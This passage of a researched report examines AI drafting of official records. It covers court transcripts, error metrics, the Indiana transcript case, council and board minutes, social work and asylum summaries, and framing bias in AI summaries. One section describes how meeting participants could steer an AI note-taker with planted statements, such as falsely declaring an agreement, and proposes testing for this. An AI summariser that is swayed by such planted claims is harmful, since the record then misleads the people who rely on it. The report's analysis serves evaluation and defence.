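AI drafts may also create work for defence lawyers. David Ferguson, who directs the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told The Park Record that it would be "unethical" for a defence lawyer to take an AI-drafted report at face value. Lawyers would have to watch the footage in more cases, and public defenders are already overworked. Estimates of the time these tools save should subtract the extra hours.

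A refusal like King County's avoids these problems only if officers comply. The supervisors in Adams's study could not tell which reports involved AI, and prosecutors are unlikely to do better just by reading. To enforce a ban or a disclosure rule, a prosecutor therefore needs regular access to the department's usage logs.

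## Producing and certifying a court transcript

Unlike someone writing a police report, the person who prepares a court transcript cannot choose what to include. The transcript becomes official when someone signs a statement certifying that it is a true and complete account of the hearing.

### Three ways to make a certified transcript

A stenographer sits in the courtroom and types on a machine with far fewer keys than an ordinary keyboard, pressing several at once to write a syllable, a word or a stock phrase. Software converts the keystrokes into English using a dictionary the stenographer has built up over the years. The stenographer can see who is speaking and interrupt if two people talk at once or a witness mumbles. Afterwards, the stenographer corrects the text and signs the certificate.

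Other courts record audio, ideally with separate microphones for the judge, the witness and each lawyer. A transcriber who may not have been in the courtroom types out the recording later. The transcriber can replay an unclear answer but can't ask the witness to repeat it. If replaying doesn't help, the transcriber has to mark the answer "inaudible".

Speech recognition software can also write the first draft from the recording, and a person then corrects and certifies it. That person types less but still has to listen to the whole recording, so checking a five-hour hearing takes about five hours at normal speed, plus time for corrections.

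The certificate may not show whether the person did this checking. In Indiana, the court reporter's signature on the electronic media containing the transcript counts as the certificate, according to Indiana Courts' *Trial Court Transcripts in Appeals* (2025). A certificate would be more useful if it stated whether the person signing it attended the hearing or listened to the whole recording, and what software wrote the first draft.

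More courts will soon have recordings to transcribe. On 10 August 2026, California's Supreme Court ruled that courts must allow electronic recording when no certified reporter is available, according to CalMatters' *No court reporter?* (2026). State law had forbidden it in most cases. Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told* reports that two legal nonprofits had asked the court to give low-income people in civil cases a right to a recording. Someone must transcribe each recording before an appeal court can read it, so the ruling will probably make AI transcription more attractive.

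### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. A tester first needs a reference transcript, which careful listeners make from the audio. The tester lines up the two texts and counts three kinds of difference:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If a witness says "I did not see the red car" and the software writes "I did see the bread car there", the software has deleted "not", substituted "bread" for "red" and inserted "there". Those three errors in seven words give a word error rate of 43%.

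The word error rate formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose a witness speaks 1,000 words, including "I did not see him with the knife", and the software drops only the "not". The error rate is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. A supplier could truthfully advertise this transcript as 99.9% accurate, even though it now reads "I did see him with the knife".

This table shows how four invented errors would score in a passage of 1,000 words.

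| Error | Word error rate | Words given to the wrong speaker | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "not" from "I did not see him" | 0.1% | 0% | Reverses the testimony |
| Drops 20 "um"s | 2% | 0% | Usually small, though a hesitation can matter |
| Gives the defence lawyer's "Objection, Your Honour, hearsay" to the bailiff | 0% | 0.4% | The defence appears not to have objected |
| Gives the prosecutor's 300-word speech to the judge | 0% | 30% | The judge appears to argue for a conviction |

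Ireland's Courts Service has released one of the few accuracy results from a court. It tested a €170,000 system, the DAR AI Assistant, on recordings from courthouses around the country. Checkers found 585 word errors in more than 30,000 words, and the service gave the word error rate as 2.2%, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). Those counts work out to just under 2%, so the service may have averaged the rates for separate recordings.

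At a word error rate of 2.2%, the transcript of a five-hour sitting at 150 words a minute would contain about 1,000 errors. That is accurate enough for the Irish system, which is used to find parts of a recording, such as where a witness talked about a car, but a person would need to correct the text before it was used in an appeal. A court that publishes such a test should also have a lawyer read the errors and report how many changed the meaning.

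### Why speaker labelling needs its own measure

Word error rate normally ignores who spoke. A transcript can have every word right and every speaker wrong, and still score 0%.

Engineers measure the accuracy of speaker labelling with the diarization error rate. They add up the time during which the software missed speech, treated silence or noise as speech, or assigned speech to the wrong person, then divide by the total speaking time. In court, this rate can be low despite serious errors, because the most important contributions are often very short. A two-second objection assigned to the wrong person adds only about 0.06% to the error rate for an hour of speech.

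A court should therefore also count speaking turns, so that a two-second objection has the same weight as a ten-minute answer. The body-camera test described earlier similarly reported the share of utterances attributed to the wrong speaker. The court should also score objections, rulings and yes-or-no answers separately.

The software usually labels voices only as "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", and someone then has to add the names. If that person mistakes the prosecutor's voice for the judge's, every line the software grouped under that voice will have the wrong name. Separate microphones make this less likely because they show which seat the sound came from.

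### The Indiana decision

On 23 July 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals decided *Williams v. State*, the appeal of a man serving 40 years in a case about the sale of drugs to someone who fatally overdosed. In a footnote quoted in Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), the court called the trial transcript "far from the best". It had found "numerous typos that change the meaning of the testimony, question, or objection", as well as wrong names for witnesses and lawyers.

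The transcript also misidentified speakers. It attributed a motion to the judge, though it presumably came from the prosecution, and an objection to the bailiff, the officer who keeps order in court, though it presumably came from Williams's side. It also attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the judge, so anyone who read it literally would think the judge had urged the jury to convict.

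The court wrote in a footnote that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript, and reminded people who use such systems that they must proofread the result. The suggestion that AI was involved was an informed guess based only on the types of error, which a careless human transcriber could also have made. The errors did not prevent the court from reviewing the case.

Judge Paul Felix wrote the decision, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*, but a linguistics blog names Judge Jeffrey Marchal. Marchal probably presided over Williams's trial, and the blog probably took his name from the decision's heading. This court appears to name the trial judge there, as in Felix's opinion in *Christain Z. Wall v. State of Indiana* (2026).

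The same blog post, Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), corrects the court on the technology, arguing that the errors almost certainly came from a speech-to-text system whose draft the court reporter failed to correct. The errors fit this explanation well because misheard words and swapped speakers are typical failures of speech recognition and speaker labelling, whereas a language model that rewrites text tends to produce smooth sentences.

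The technologies are less distinct than the post suggests. One reader replied that several popular speech recognition models use the same underlying design as chatbots, and that some products add a language model. The reporter could also have used an AI assistant to revise the text.

A court rule that covers only "generative AI" might not apply to the software that most likely caused the errors in Indiana. A safer rule would cover any software that drafts or changes the words or speaker names in a transcript.

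Lawyers are supposed to catch such errors, but Simple Justice points out that many don't check and many can't remember exactly who said what. A lawyer who takes over for the appeal wasn't at the trial. The recording is the best remedy. The *Indiana Rules of Trial Procedure* require courts to make one even when a stenographer is present, and they allow the parties to request a copy. A lawyer who finds a mistake can then ask for a correction during the appeal.

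A single wrong phrase can also create a legal dispute. In *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan, an AI-generated transcript of a police interview seemed to show the defendant asking for a lawyer. American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for one, so the defendant tried to have his statements excluded. In June 2026, the judge rejected the transcript's version and refused to exclude them, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026). The error would have helped the defendant, so prosecutors have as much reason as defence lawyers to check AI transcripts.

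### Dialects and accents

Human transcripts have caused the opposite problem. According to the written record, a Louisiana suspect told detectives, "just give me a lawyer dog". In 2017, the state's Supreme Court declined to hear his case, and one justice wrote that the reference to a "lawyer dog" was too ambiguous to count as a request for a lawyer. With a comma after "lawyer", "dog" is a slang way of addressing the detective. Testers usually remove punctuation before calculating a word error rate, so the missing comma would not count as an error.

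In the best-known study of human court reporters, *Testifying while black* (2019), the linguist Taylor Jones and colleagues played recorded sentences of African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia. The reporters got about 83% of the words right, although their profession certifies people at 95% or higher. They transcribed only about 60% of the sentences without error. When asked to paraphrase what they had heard, they were right about a third of the time.

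Grammar causes some of these errors. In African American English, "he don't be in that neighbourhood" means that he isn't usually there. A reporter who doesn't know this use of "be" may write something else that seems to make sense, and the transcript then omits the witness's evidence about where someone spends time. The reporters in the study heard short sentences without context and couldn't interrupt to ask a question, so they might do better at a trial. The study still shows that a certificate of accuracy doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for every speaker.

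Speech recognition software had a similar problem. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Current software makes far fewer errors overall, but the gap between groups may not have closed, so a court has to test for it in the product it plans to use.

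The Irish test is more recent and more encouraging. TheStory.ie reports that the Courts Service was worried about strong accents and local expressions but found that poor audio caused far more trouble. Its plans include better sound equipment and custom dictionaries. Better microphones are probably the best first purchase for most courts, since they also help human transcribers.

However, an overall error rate doesn't show whether the software makes many more errors for some speakers than for others. Suppose it gets 1.5% of words wrong for the speakers who account for 90% of the words in a test, and 8.5% wrong for the speakers who account for the other 10%. The overall rate is 2.2%, the same as in Ireland, but the rate for the smaller group is nearly six times as high as for the larger one. A court should ask for separate results for the accents and dialects it hears most often, and for people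 who testify in a second language or have a speech impairment.

The *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would order a study of whether speech recognition alters the record of what such speakers say in court. The study should also test human reporters on the same recordings. Without that comparison, a court could reject speech recognition for bias and keep human reporters who are equally biased, or the reverse.

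### How courts are using AI transcripts

Kerala, a state in southern India, has gone furthest in adopting AI transcription. From November 2025, its High Court required trial courts to record witness depositions with an AI tool called Adalat AI. In India, a deposition is the evidence a witness gives in court, and judges have traditionally dictated it to a typist. Once the deposition is signed, the court uploads it to its case system, where the parties can read it. If the tool fails, a court can use another transcription platform, but only one that the High Court's IT directorate has vetted.

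Indian criminal procedure adds an older safeguard, in which the court reads the evidence back to the witness and corrects it if necessary. If the witness disputes a passage and the judge declines to change it, the judge can note the objection on the record. This is a much better time to find a dropped "not" than a year later on appeal, because the witness, the lawyers and the judge have just heard the answer. The safeguard works only if someone actually reads the text aloud and the witness understands the language it is written in.

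England and Wales are still testing AI transcription. In April 2026, the government announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe, the Ministry of Justice's AI tool, could produce Crown Court transcripts to the required standard, faster and more cheaply than the companies that now make them. The announcement, *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* (2026), gave no error rate. The transcription contracts come up for renewal in 2027, according to Canadian Lawyer's *His Majesty's Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service*, so the ministry has a reason to want results soon.

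Experience with the tool elsewhere is only a rough guide. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presents it as a practical example for other public bodies, but its case study covers probation officers' meetings. A jury trial has many more speakers, and they interrupt each other. Courts and tribunals are also piloting the tool to replace manual note-taking, and it can turn speech into "structured case notes", according to the Justice AI Unit's *Our Work*. Those notes are summaries, which a judge may find useful but the court shouldn't file as a transcript. Good results with summaries don't establish that the tool is ready to produce transcripts.

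In Lawrence County, Ohio, a person certifies the transcript, so the parties have someone to question about it. This protects them only if that person has enough time to listen to the recording. Ireland avoids the issue by keeping its AI text unofficial. Only judges and court staff will use the text, and they must check it against the audio before relying on it. Outside companies will continue to make the transcripts.

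### Court reporters and victims' campaigners

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), which represents American stenographers, bases its case on appeals, arguing that without a proper record, an appeal court may have to rely on the best evidence left, including the memory of the person appealing. The association's 2026 position is that AI is acceptable as "a supplemental tool" but can't create and preserve the record as well as a trained, certified person, according to *Will AI Replace Court Reporters?* (2026).

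That article adds that an AI system can't swear an oath or take responsibility for a word. This is true, and it is a reason to have a person sign the transcript, but that person could be certifying a corrected AI draft. The stronger argument for a stenographer is that someone in the room can ask a witness to speak up, while no later correction can recover an answer the microphone missed. The association's members also have jobs to protect, and its argument doesn't help a court that can't find a stenographer.

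Victims' campaigners are concerned first with cost, because victims in England and Wales have had to pay hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds to find out exactly what was said in court. Charlotte Schreurs, a survivor who founded the campaign Open Justice For All, welcomes AI transcription because she believes transcripts help victims to recover and make the courts more accountable. For a victim who can't afford an excellent transcript, a cheap one with a few mistakes may be much better than none.

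Brett Dixon, vice-president of the Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, said that AI could reduce "prohibitively high transcription costs" if it operates fairly, but he wants courts to keep the audio so that people can verify the text, Canadian Lawyer reports.

The two sides are partly talking about different documents. From spring 2027, victims in Crown Court cases will be able to request free transcripts of the judge's sentencing remarks. These are about the easiest part of a trial for speech recognition, because one person speaks, usually without interruption and close to a microphone. The judge could also read the draft before the court releases it. A contested cross-examination is far harder to transcribe, and a wrong word could decide an appeal. A court could therefore begin with AI drafts of sentencing remarks and keep paying for full human transcripts of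 disputed evidence until its own tests show that corrected AI drafts are as accurate.

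## Writing minutes and notes of case meetings

Good minutes record what the meeting decided and why, which members dissented, and who must do what by when. Unlike a court transcript, they leave out most of what people said. *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (2026), a survey of research on software for council records, treats minutes as a specialised kind of summary centred on decisions.

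Short minutes let staff quickly find the decisions they have to act on. They also let members think aloud without seeing every half-formed remark in print. But someone has to judge what mattered, and when an AI system writes the first draft, it does so before the clerk does.

### How a summary can miss the decision

Suppose a council committee spends forty minutes discussing parking at a proposed nursery. Then the fire adviser says, "There's only one way out of the upper floor," and the committee refuses the application for that reason. A summary that gives each topic space in proportion to discussion time might have five sentences on parking, one on the refusal and none on the fire exit. Every sentence would be true, but the applicant would conclude that parking was the problem, pay for more spaces and reapply without adding a second exit.

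Something similar has happened in social work. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, described AI-written records that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the social worker needed them to cover parents' distressing arguments at home. He was speaking at a webinar held by a Scottish centre for children's care, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

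AI summaries can also leave out business that takes only a few seconds. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a language model's lists of the issues at Californian council meetings with lists made by research assistants. For one meeting in Compton, the assistants listed 35 issues and the model 26, and 14 of the assistants' issues had no match in the model's list. The model reliably found the substantive issues, and its vote counts were highly accurate. Most of the items it dropped or merged were routine, such as closed-session announcements and the "consent calendar", a batch of items that a council approves in one vote.

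That flaw matters little in research on public debate, but in minutes it could remove the only record that the council authorised a contract. The clerk should therefore check the draft against the agenda and a list, made during the meeting, of each vote and the reason that decided it.

### What studies of meeting summaries measure

Recent studies disagree about what a good summary is, so their scores need careful reading. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 114 meetings, 34 of them city council meetings. All three researchers work at Cisco, which makes the Webex meeting software. GPT-5.1 scored highest for completeness, at 0.886 out of 1. The older GPT-4.1 mini scored highest for accuracy, at only 0.583, but the differences in accuracy between the models were not statistically significant.

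The share of false statements may be lower than 42%. AI judges compared each summary with a reference that AI models had also written, so they could mark down a true detail that the reference lacked. The completeness score could also be too generous, since a summary that left out the fire exit would lose nothing if the reference left it out too.

It is also unclear whether human minutes are a good standard for judging AI ones. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written summaries scored well below those of the leading models and even below those of the weakest small model. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) treats the human minutes as authoritative. Its checkers label a true fact, such as the meeting having lasted two hours, "non-salient" if the minute-taker left it out. The same brief minutes could therefore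 score badly in the first study and be the standard in the second.

The second study's method is useful to a council that trusts its existing minutes. Checkers separately assess whether the draft contains each fact in the human minutes, whether the transcript supports each fact in the draft, and whether the minute-taker thought that fact worth recording. A council could try this on a few past meetings before it buys a tool, and should include some with bad sound. In 30 days of quality data on 2,178 Webex meetings, Zhong and colleagues found that 254 (12%) had both a poor transcript and a lot of noise.

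### Minute in British councils

The British government's Incubator for AI built Minute to turn recordings of meetings into summaries in set formats. *It only takes a minute* (Rumens, 2025) describes a version for planning committees that West Berkshire Council helped to test. Minute transcribes the video, uses the agenda to predict where each item starts, and drafts the minutes item by item. An officer then corrects the draft, by hand or with the AI's help, and publishes it.

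Minutes that follow the agenda should be less likely to omit a routine item, because each item has its own section. Within an item, forty minutes of discussion about parking could still overshadow a point about the fire exit. If Minute misplaces the boundary between two items, a decision could also appear under the wrong application, so the officer should check the boundaries first.

The published results are mostly about time and satisfaction. More than 400 people at 22 councils tested Minute in 2025, in meetings ranging from committees to safeguarding reviews. Some users said it halved their note-taking time, and one council estimated a cut of up to 90% in the time spent recapping meetings, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. Transcribing a meeting cost about 50p. The time savings are users' own estimates, and the Manchester police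 trial showed that people can believe they are working faster when they are not.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for Minute. In September 2026, the government's page *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* still described full publication of Minute's early central-government results as "forthcoming". Councils that withdrew before the pilot had also raised concerns about the early version's limited audio playback. This is a serious defect in a tool that relies on human checking, because an officer who can't easily replay a disputed sentence will probably trust the transcript.

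Housing officers will be the first to use Minute's successor, Local Transcribe. MHCLG plans continuous automated checks of the tool's transcripts and summaries, partly to "move away from periodic manual reviews". Automated checks can cover far more records than people can. But if they use an AI judge with an AI-written reference, they could have the same blind spot as in the Cisco study, so the ministry should keep comparing some records with the recordings by hand.

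### Why Perth's council refused

On 29 April 2026, the council of Perth, in Western Australia, voted 5–4 against letting staff use Microsoft Copilot to record meetings of three committees, which dealt with audit and risk, the chief executive's performance, and policy and governance. Under the proposal, the minute-taker would have reviewed every AI summary. Staff already used Copilot at budget workshops. They were also short-handed; *Staff Woes Forcing City of Perth to Turn to AI* (Palmer, 2026) reports that eight people in governance and support roles had left since August.

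One objection was that the minutes might be inaccurate. Deputy Lord Mayor David Goncalves told the council that AI can invent things, drop context and attribute words to the wrong person, but he called these risks "manageable but only with human oversight". Another councillor, Viktor Ko, asked who would be responsible if the minutes were wrong.

The harder dispute was over who could check the minutes. Goncalves wanted councillors to be able to request confidential copies of the recordings or transcripts. Staff replied that these were "working materials" and that state law did not automatically entitle councillors to see them. The council rejected the proposal 7–2 (Palmer, 2026, *City of Perth Knocks Back Staff Plea to Use AI*).

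Lord Mayor Bruce Reynolds argued that the council had taken minutes in the traditional way for years "without a problem". That is weak evidence of accuracy, because without a recording, members can check handwritten minutes only against their memories. Still, Perth's councillors had reason to hesitate over a tool that writes minutes from a recording they might not be able to hear. A council should decide who may hear the recording before its members vote on the software.

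### Board minutes

Company boards worry more that AI notes will record too much than that they will leave something out. The Canadian law firm Torys (2024), warning about litigation risk, points out that ordinary minutes don't usually attribute exact words to each person. AI note-takers can record who said what. In a lawsuit, the other side may be able to demand those notes as well as the approved minutes.

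A director might ask, "Are we sure this is legal?" and the company's lawyer might explain that it is. The minutes might record that the board took legal advice. If the AI notes include the question but not the answer, an opposing lawyer could present a sensible question as a sign of guilt. Fuller notes can also help directors by proving that they asked. A shareholder might reasonably distrust a company that keeps its notes brief only to avoid embarrassment.

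An AI draft can also influence how much emphasis the minutes give each topic. A company secretary normally decides which topics deserve a paragraph, and the directors then approve the minutes. A secretary who starts from an AI draft may correct every fact but still give each topic as much space as the draft did. Writing down the decisions and the main reasons before opening the draft would reduce this influence. The company also needs a rule on whether to delete the AI material once the board has approved the minutes.

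### Social work meetings

Directors can correct their own minutes, but a child discussed at a case meeting may not see the record until adulthood, if ever. By then it may have influenced where the child lived.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's study is the main evidence on how British social workers use these tools. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Some social workers said the tools halved the time they spent producing documents, while others said they saved two or three minutes now and then. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that several described finishing work at a normal hour for the first time in years.

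The social worker whose tool had added suicidal thoughts to a record removed them before the record reached the council's system. Other social workers found wrong names. Some checked more thoroughly than others, and some who went through every line saved no time. None said that AI errors remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. This is consistent with people missing some of their own errors.

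Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often. A social worker who remembers one alarming sentence may have read ten records or a thousand. The interviewees had also chosen to take part, and many of them liked the tools. To find the rate, someone would have to compare a random sample of filed records with their recordings.

Most local authorities have not done this. Their evaluations focused on time saved, although a few examined quality in depth and involved people with experience of care. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Parker accepts that, with responsible use, the records could be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

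In a pilot of a tool called Magic Notes at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, staff saved up to nine hours a week on average, according to Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services. Some staff said that writing notes by hand had taken up 30% to 40% of complex meetings. Morgan requires staff to edit every note, and managers check that records are personal to the child and don't look AI-written. That check may catch stock phrases, but it could miss false statements that seem specific to the child.

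Families seem to care a great deal about whether someone checks AI summaries. Jed Meers of the University of York randomly assigned English carers to read about a care assessment with handwritten notes, with an AI summary that a social worker checked, or with an AI summary and no mention of a check. Ratings fell on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. Carers rated the checked AI summary above handwritten notes for transparency, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. They were judging an imagined assessment, so the experiment did not test whether the checks work.

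Case meetings also bring together organisations with different rules on AI transcription. Some local authorities ban it in statutory work, and some police forces ban it in meetings with social workers and children. The chair should find out which rules apply before anyone starts recording.

### Asylum interviews

In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted AI summaries of asylum interviews, a related kind of record. The interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and officials may have to read them to decide a claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials who had an AI summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than those without one, a saving of 32%. The Home Office has also published an error figure for the summaries.

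Specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this result covers only the summaries that passed the check. Even after this screening, 23% of the 26 users who answered a survey (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, which made them slower to check.

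The tool came into regular use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, the summary can only help them find their way around a case or refresh their memory. The Home Office should therefore check whether decision-makers are saving time because they find information faster or because they skip some of the evidence.

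Critics object that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants about the tool or let them see and correct the summaries. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, want the tool suspended and say that caseworkers have no duty to check a summary against the transcript. Sara Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a campaign group that commissioned a legal opinion from three barristers. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the barristers concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of AI are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it. Even if a court disagreed, showing applicants the summary before the decision would be a useful check, because they are the people most likely to notice that it has left out a threat or changed a date.

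### Speaking for the note-taker

People who know that software is writing the record can choose their words to influence it. A manager might end a long argument by saying "so the main point we've agreed is the new budget" when nobody has agreed to it. Someone else might keep repeating a favourite proposal. A summary made from the transcript could give both more prominence than a human clerk would after seeing the others shake their heads.

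Police officers and doctors already say things aloud so that the recorder captures them, but little research seems to exist on how often people do this in meetings or how well it works. Recording can also discourage people from speaking. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that recording devices made some children uncomfortable, particularly those with bad memories of police interviews, and some social workers avoid the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia. A short summary of such a meeting might reflect the person's reaction to being recorded as much as their views.

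An institution can test whether a participant could steer the summaries its tool writes. It could take an old transcript, add one sentence in which a participant claims that the meeting agreed to something, and compare the summaries with and without it. In live meetings, the chair can read each decision aloud, so that the software has a clear statement to record, and ask whether anyone objects before moving on.

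## Checking how the record describes people and events

A record can pass a fact check and still give readers the wrong idea of what happened through its word choice, order and emphasis. Researchers call this effect framing, and the fair wording test is meant to catch it.

### How true sentences mislead

All the sentences in this table are invented. Each pair describes the same event.

| Choice | Closer to the source | Misleading version | What a reader may conclude |
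|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive verb | "PC Lane pushed Mr Reed, and he fell." | "Mr Reed was pushed and fell." | Anyone could have pushed him |
| Reporting verb | "She says she took the tablets." | "She claims she took the tablets." | She may be lying |
| Order of events | "PC Lane grabbed his arm. He shouted." | "He shouted. PC Lane grabbed his arm." | The officer was responding to a threat |
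| Technical term | "She stopped the tablets because they made her sick." | "She is non-compliant with medication." | She is careless about her health |
| Hedge | "He thinks the car was blue." | "He says the car was blue." | He is sure |
| Emotion | "She cried and said she would manage at home." | "She said she would manage at home." | She is happy to go home |

A checker who checks each sentence separately will miss that the record reverses the order of events, because he did shout and the officer did grab his arm.

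Real medical notes contain similar wording. *Beyond Words*, which proposes exercises for medical students, contrasts a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording leaves room to doubt the pain, which the first treats as a fact. *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* quotes a note about a driver who "claims being dizzy". "Says" is usually the safest verb, but it can mislead if the record uses it for one person's account and presents the other's as fact.

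Quoting people exactly doesn't always solve the problem. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* gives the example of a note in which the patient states that a wound "busted open". The quotation may be accurate, but it draws attention to how the patient talks and adds nothing about the wound. An institution could reserve quotation marks for statements whose exact wording matters, such as threats or refusals, and apply that rule to everyone in the record.

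### Whether wording changes decisions

In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues wrote two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. One note used stigmatising language and the other neutral language. They randomly assigned one of the notes to each of 413 medical students and doctors in training. Those who read the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards the patient and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain. HCPLive reports that the doctors in training averaged 18.7 after the stigmatising note and 23.0 after the neutral one, on a scale where a higher score means a more positive attitude.

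This is good evidence that the wording of a note can affect treatment. But the two notes differed in many phrases, so the experiment didn't measure how much harm one use of "claims" does on its own. A doctor who could see the man in pain might also be less influenced by the note.

Loaded wording may also distract people from the facts. For *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (2024), Wesevich, Langan and colleagues played 169 trainees recordings of handoffs, in which one doctor briefs the next about a patient. After handoffs that blamed the patient or a parent, 77% correctly answered a question about a key clinical fact, compared with 93% after neutral versions.

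Clearer instructions in the neutral versions may explain part of that gap. In one pair, the correct answer was to let the patient eat. The biased version read "You can let her eat if she's bugging you", while the neutral one was an instruction to order her a diet.

The same pair shows that neutral wording can omit facts. In the biased version, a woman with diabetes halved her dose because she "thought she was getting hypoglycemic but never actually checked her blood glucose". In the neutral version, she halved it "after experiencing hypoglycemic symptoms". This removes the scolding, but also the fact that she never measured her glucose. A fair note could read: "She suspected low blood sugar and halved her dose. She had not measured her glucose."

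People wrote the wording in both experiments. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* tested AI-written wording, although only on shoppers. The researchers chose product reviews whose AI summaries had sharply changed the tone, for example from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the reviews or the summaries. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The typical effect is probably much smaller, because the researchers picked extreme examples.

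### Whether AI adds slanted wording

One way to check whether a model describes people differently is to change who the record is about and keep everything else the same. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people in London. He paired each description with a copy in which only the person's gender was changed, so that Mrs Smith, for example, became Mr Smith. Four models summarised both versions: Gemma (Google, 2024), Llama 3 (Meta, 2024), T5 (Google, 2019) and BART (Meta, 2019).

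Gemma's summaries differed most between men and women. They mentioned health problems more often for men and described men's disabilities more bluntly. The word "complex" appeared 167 times in summaries about men and 105 times in those about women, and "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women. In one pair about an 84-year-old living alone, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's summary referred to "subsequent health complications". A manager deciding whom to help first would probably choose the man in both cases.

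Rickman also searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 across all the models' summaries. The bias in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from leaving out women's problems, and a checker looking only for false statements would have missed most of it.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but the two older models showed some. BART, for example, ended one woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". The man's summary did not include this.

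These results don't show that Llama 3 is safe or that current Google models are biased. The study used small versions of Gemma and Llama 3 and descriptions of no more than 500 words. Llama 3 had also corrected the descriptions and swapped the genders, so it was summarising its own text, which may have helped it. Other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. A council should therefore test the model it plans to use on its own records. The study also did not measure whether any woman would have received less care.

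Axon ran a similar test of Draft One for racial bias. According to its *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), the company used 382 sample reports and changed only the suspect's race in the transcripts, to Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or a neutral term. It then compared the drafts for consistency with the transcript, completeness and the number of incriminating words, such as "fled" instead of "left". It found no statistically significant differences between races. A second study, in which the race came from the report's form instead of the transcript, also found no statistically significant differences.

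These results are encouraging, but Axon's summary gives no counts or margins of error, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the tests could have missed. Comparing results across races also can't reveal a slant that affects all groups equally. If Draft One changed "left" to "fled" for every suspect, all the groups would score the same. Both tests started from transcripts, so they could not detect the extra errors that speech recognition may make with some dialects.

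Studies of other kinds of text suggest that language models often change the tone of what they summarise. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 American news interviews. Another model classified each interview and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on the summarising model. Complete reversals were rare, and the most common change was from negative to neutral. A similar change in a care record could make a distressing conversation look routine. The study used mostly small, older models, and tone is a crude measure, since a summary can replace "left" with "fled" without changing category.

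Newer models still change how certain a statement sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, models including some from 2026 changed the certainty of 11% to 38% of the medical sentences they paraphrased, and most models made sentences more certain more often than less certain. Repeated rewriting made this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made about 20% of sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. A medical note could go through several rewrites if AI turns it into a referral letter and then summarises the letter. When models worked on whole radiology reports, the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences changed, although the researchers had validated that measure less thoroughly.

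### The AI scribe as an author

In an article in *The Lancet*, Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods suggest that an AI scribe is more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer. According to Durham University, they worry that a scribe built around standard medical facts will leave out a patient's emotions, doubts, living conditions and own explanation of the illness. Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* adds that patients who sense this may start to withhold parts of their story.

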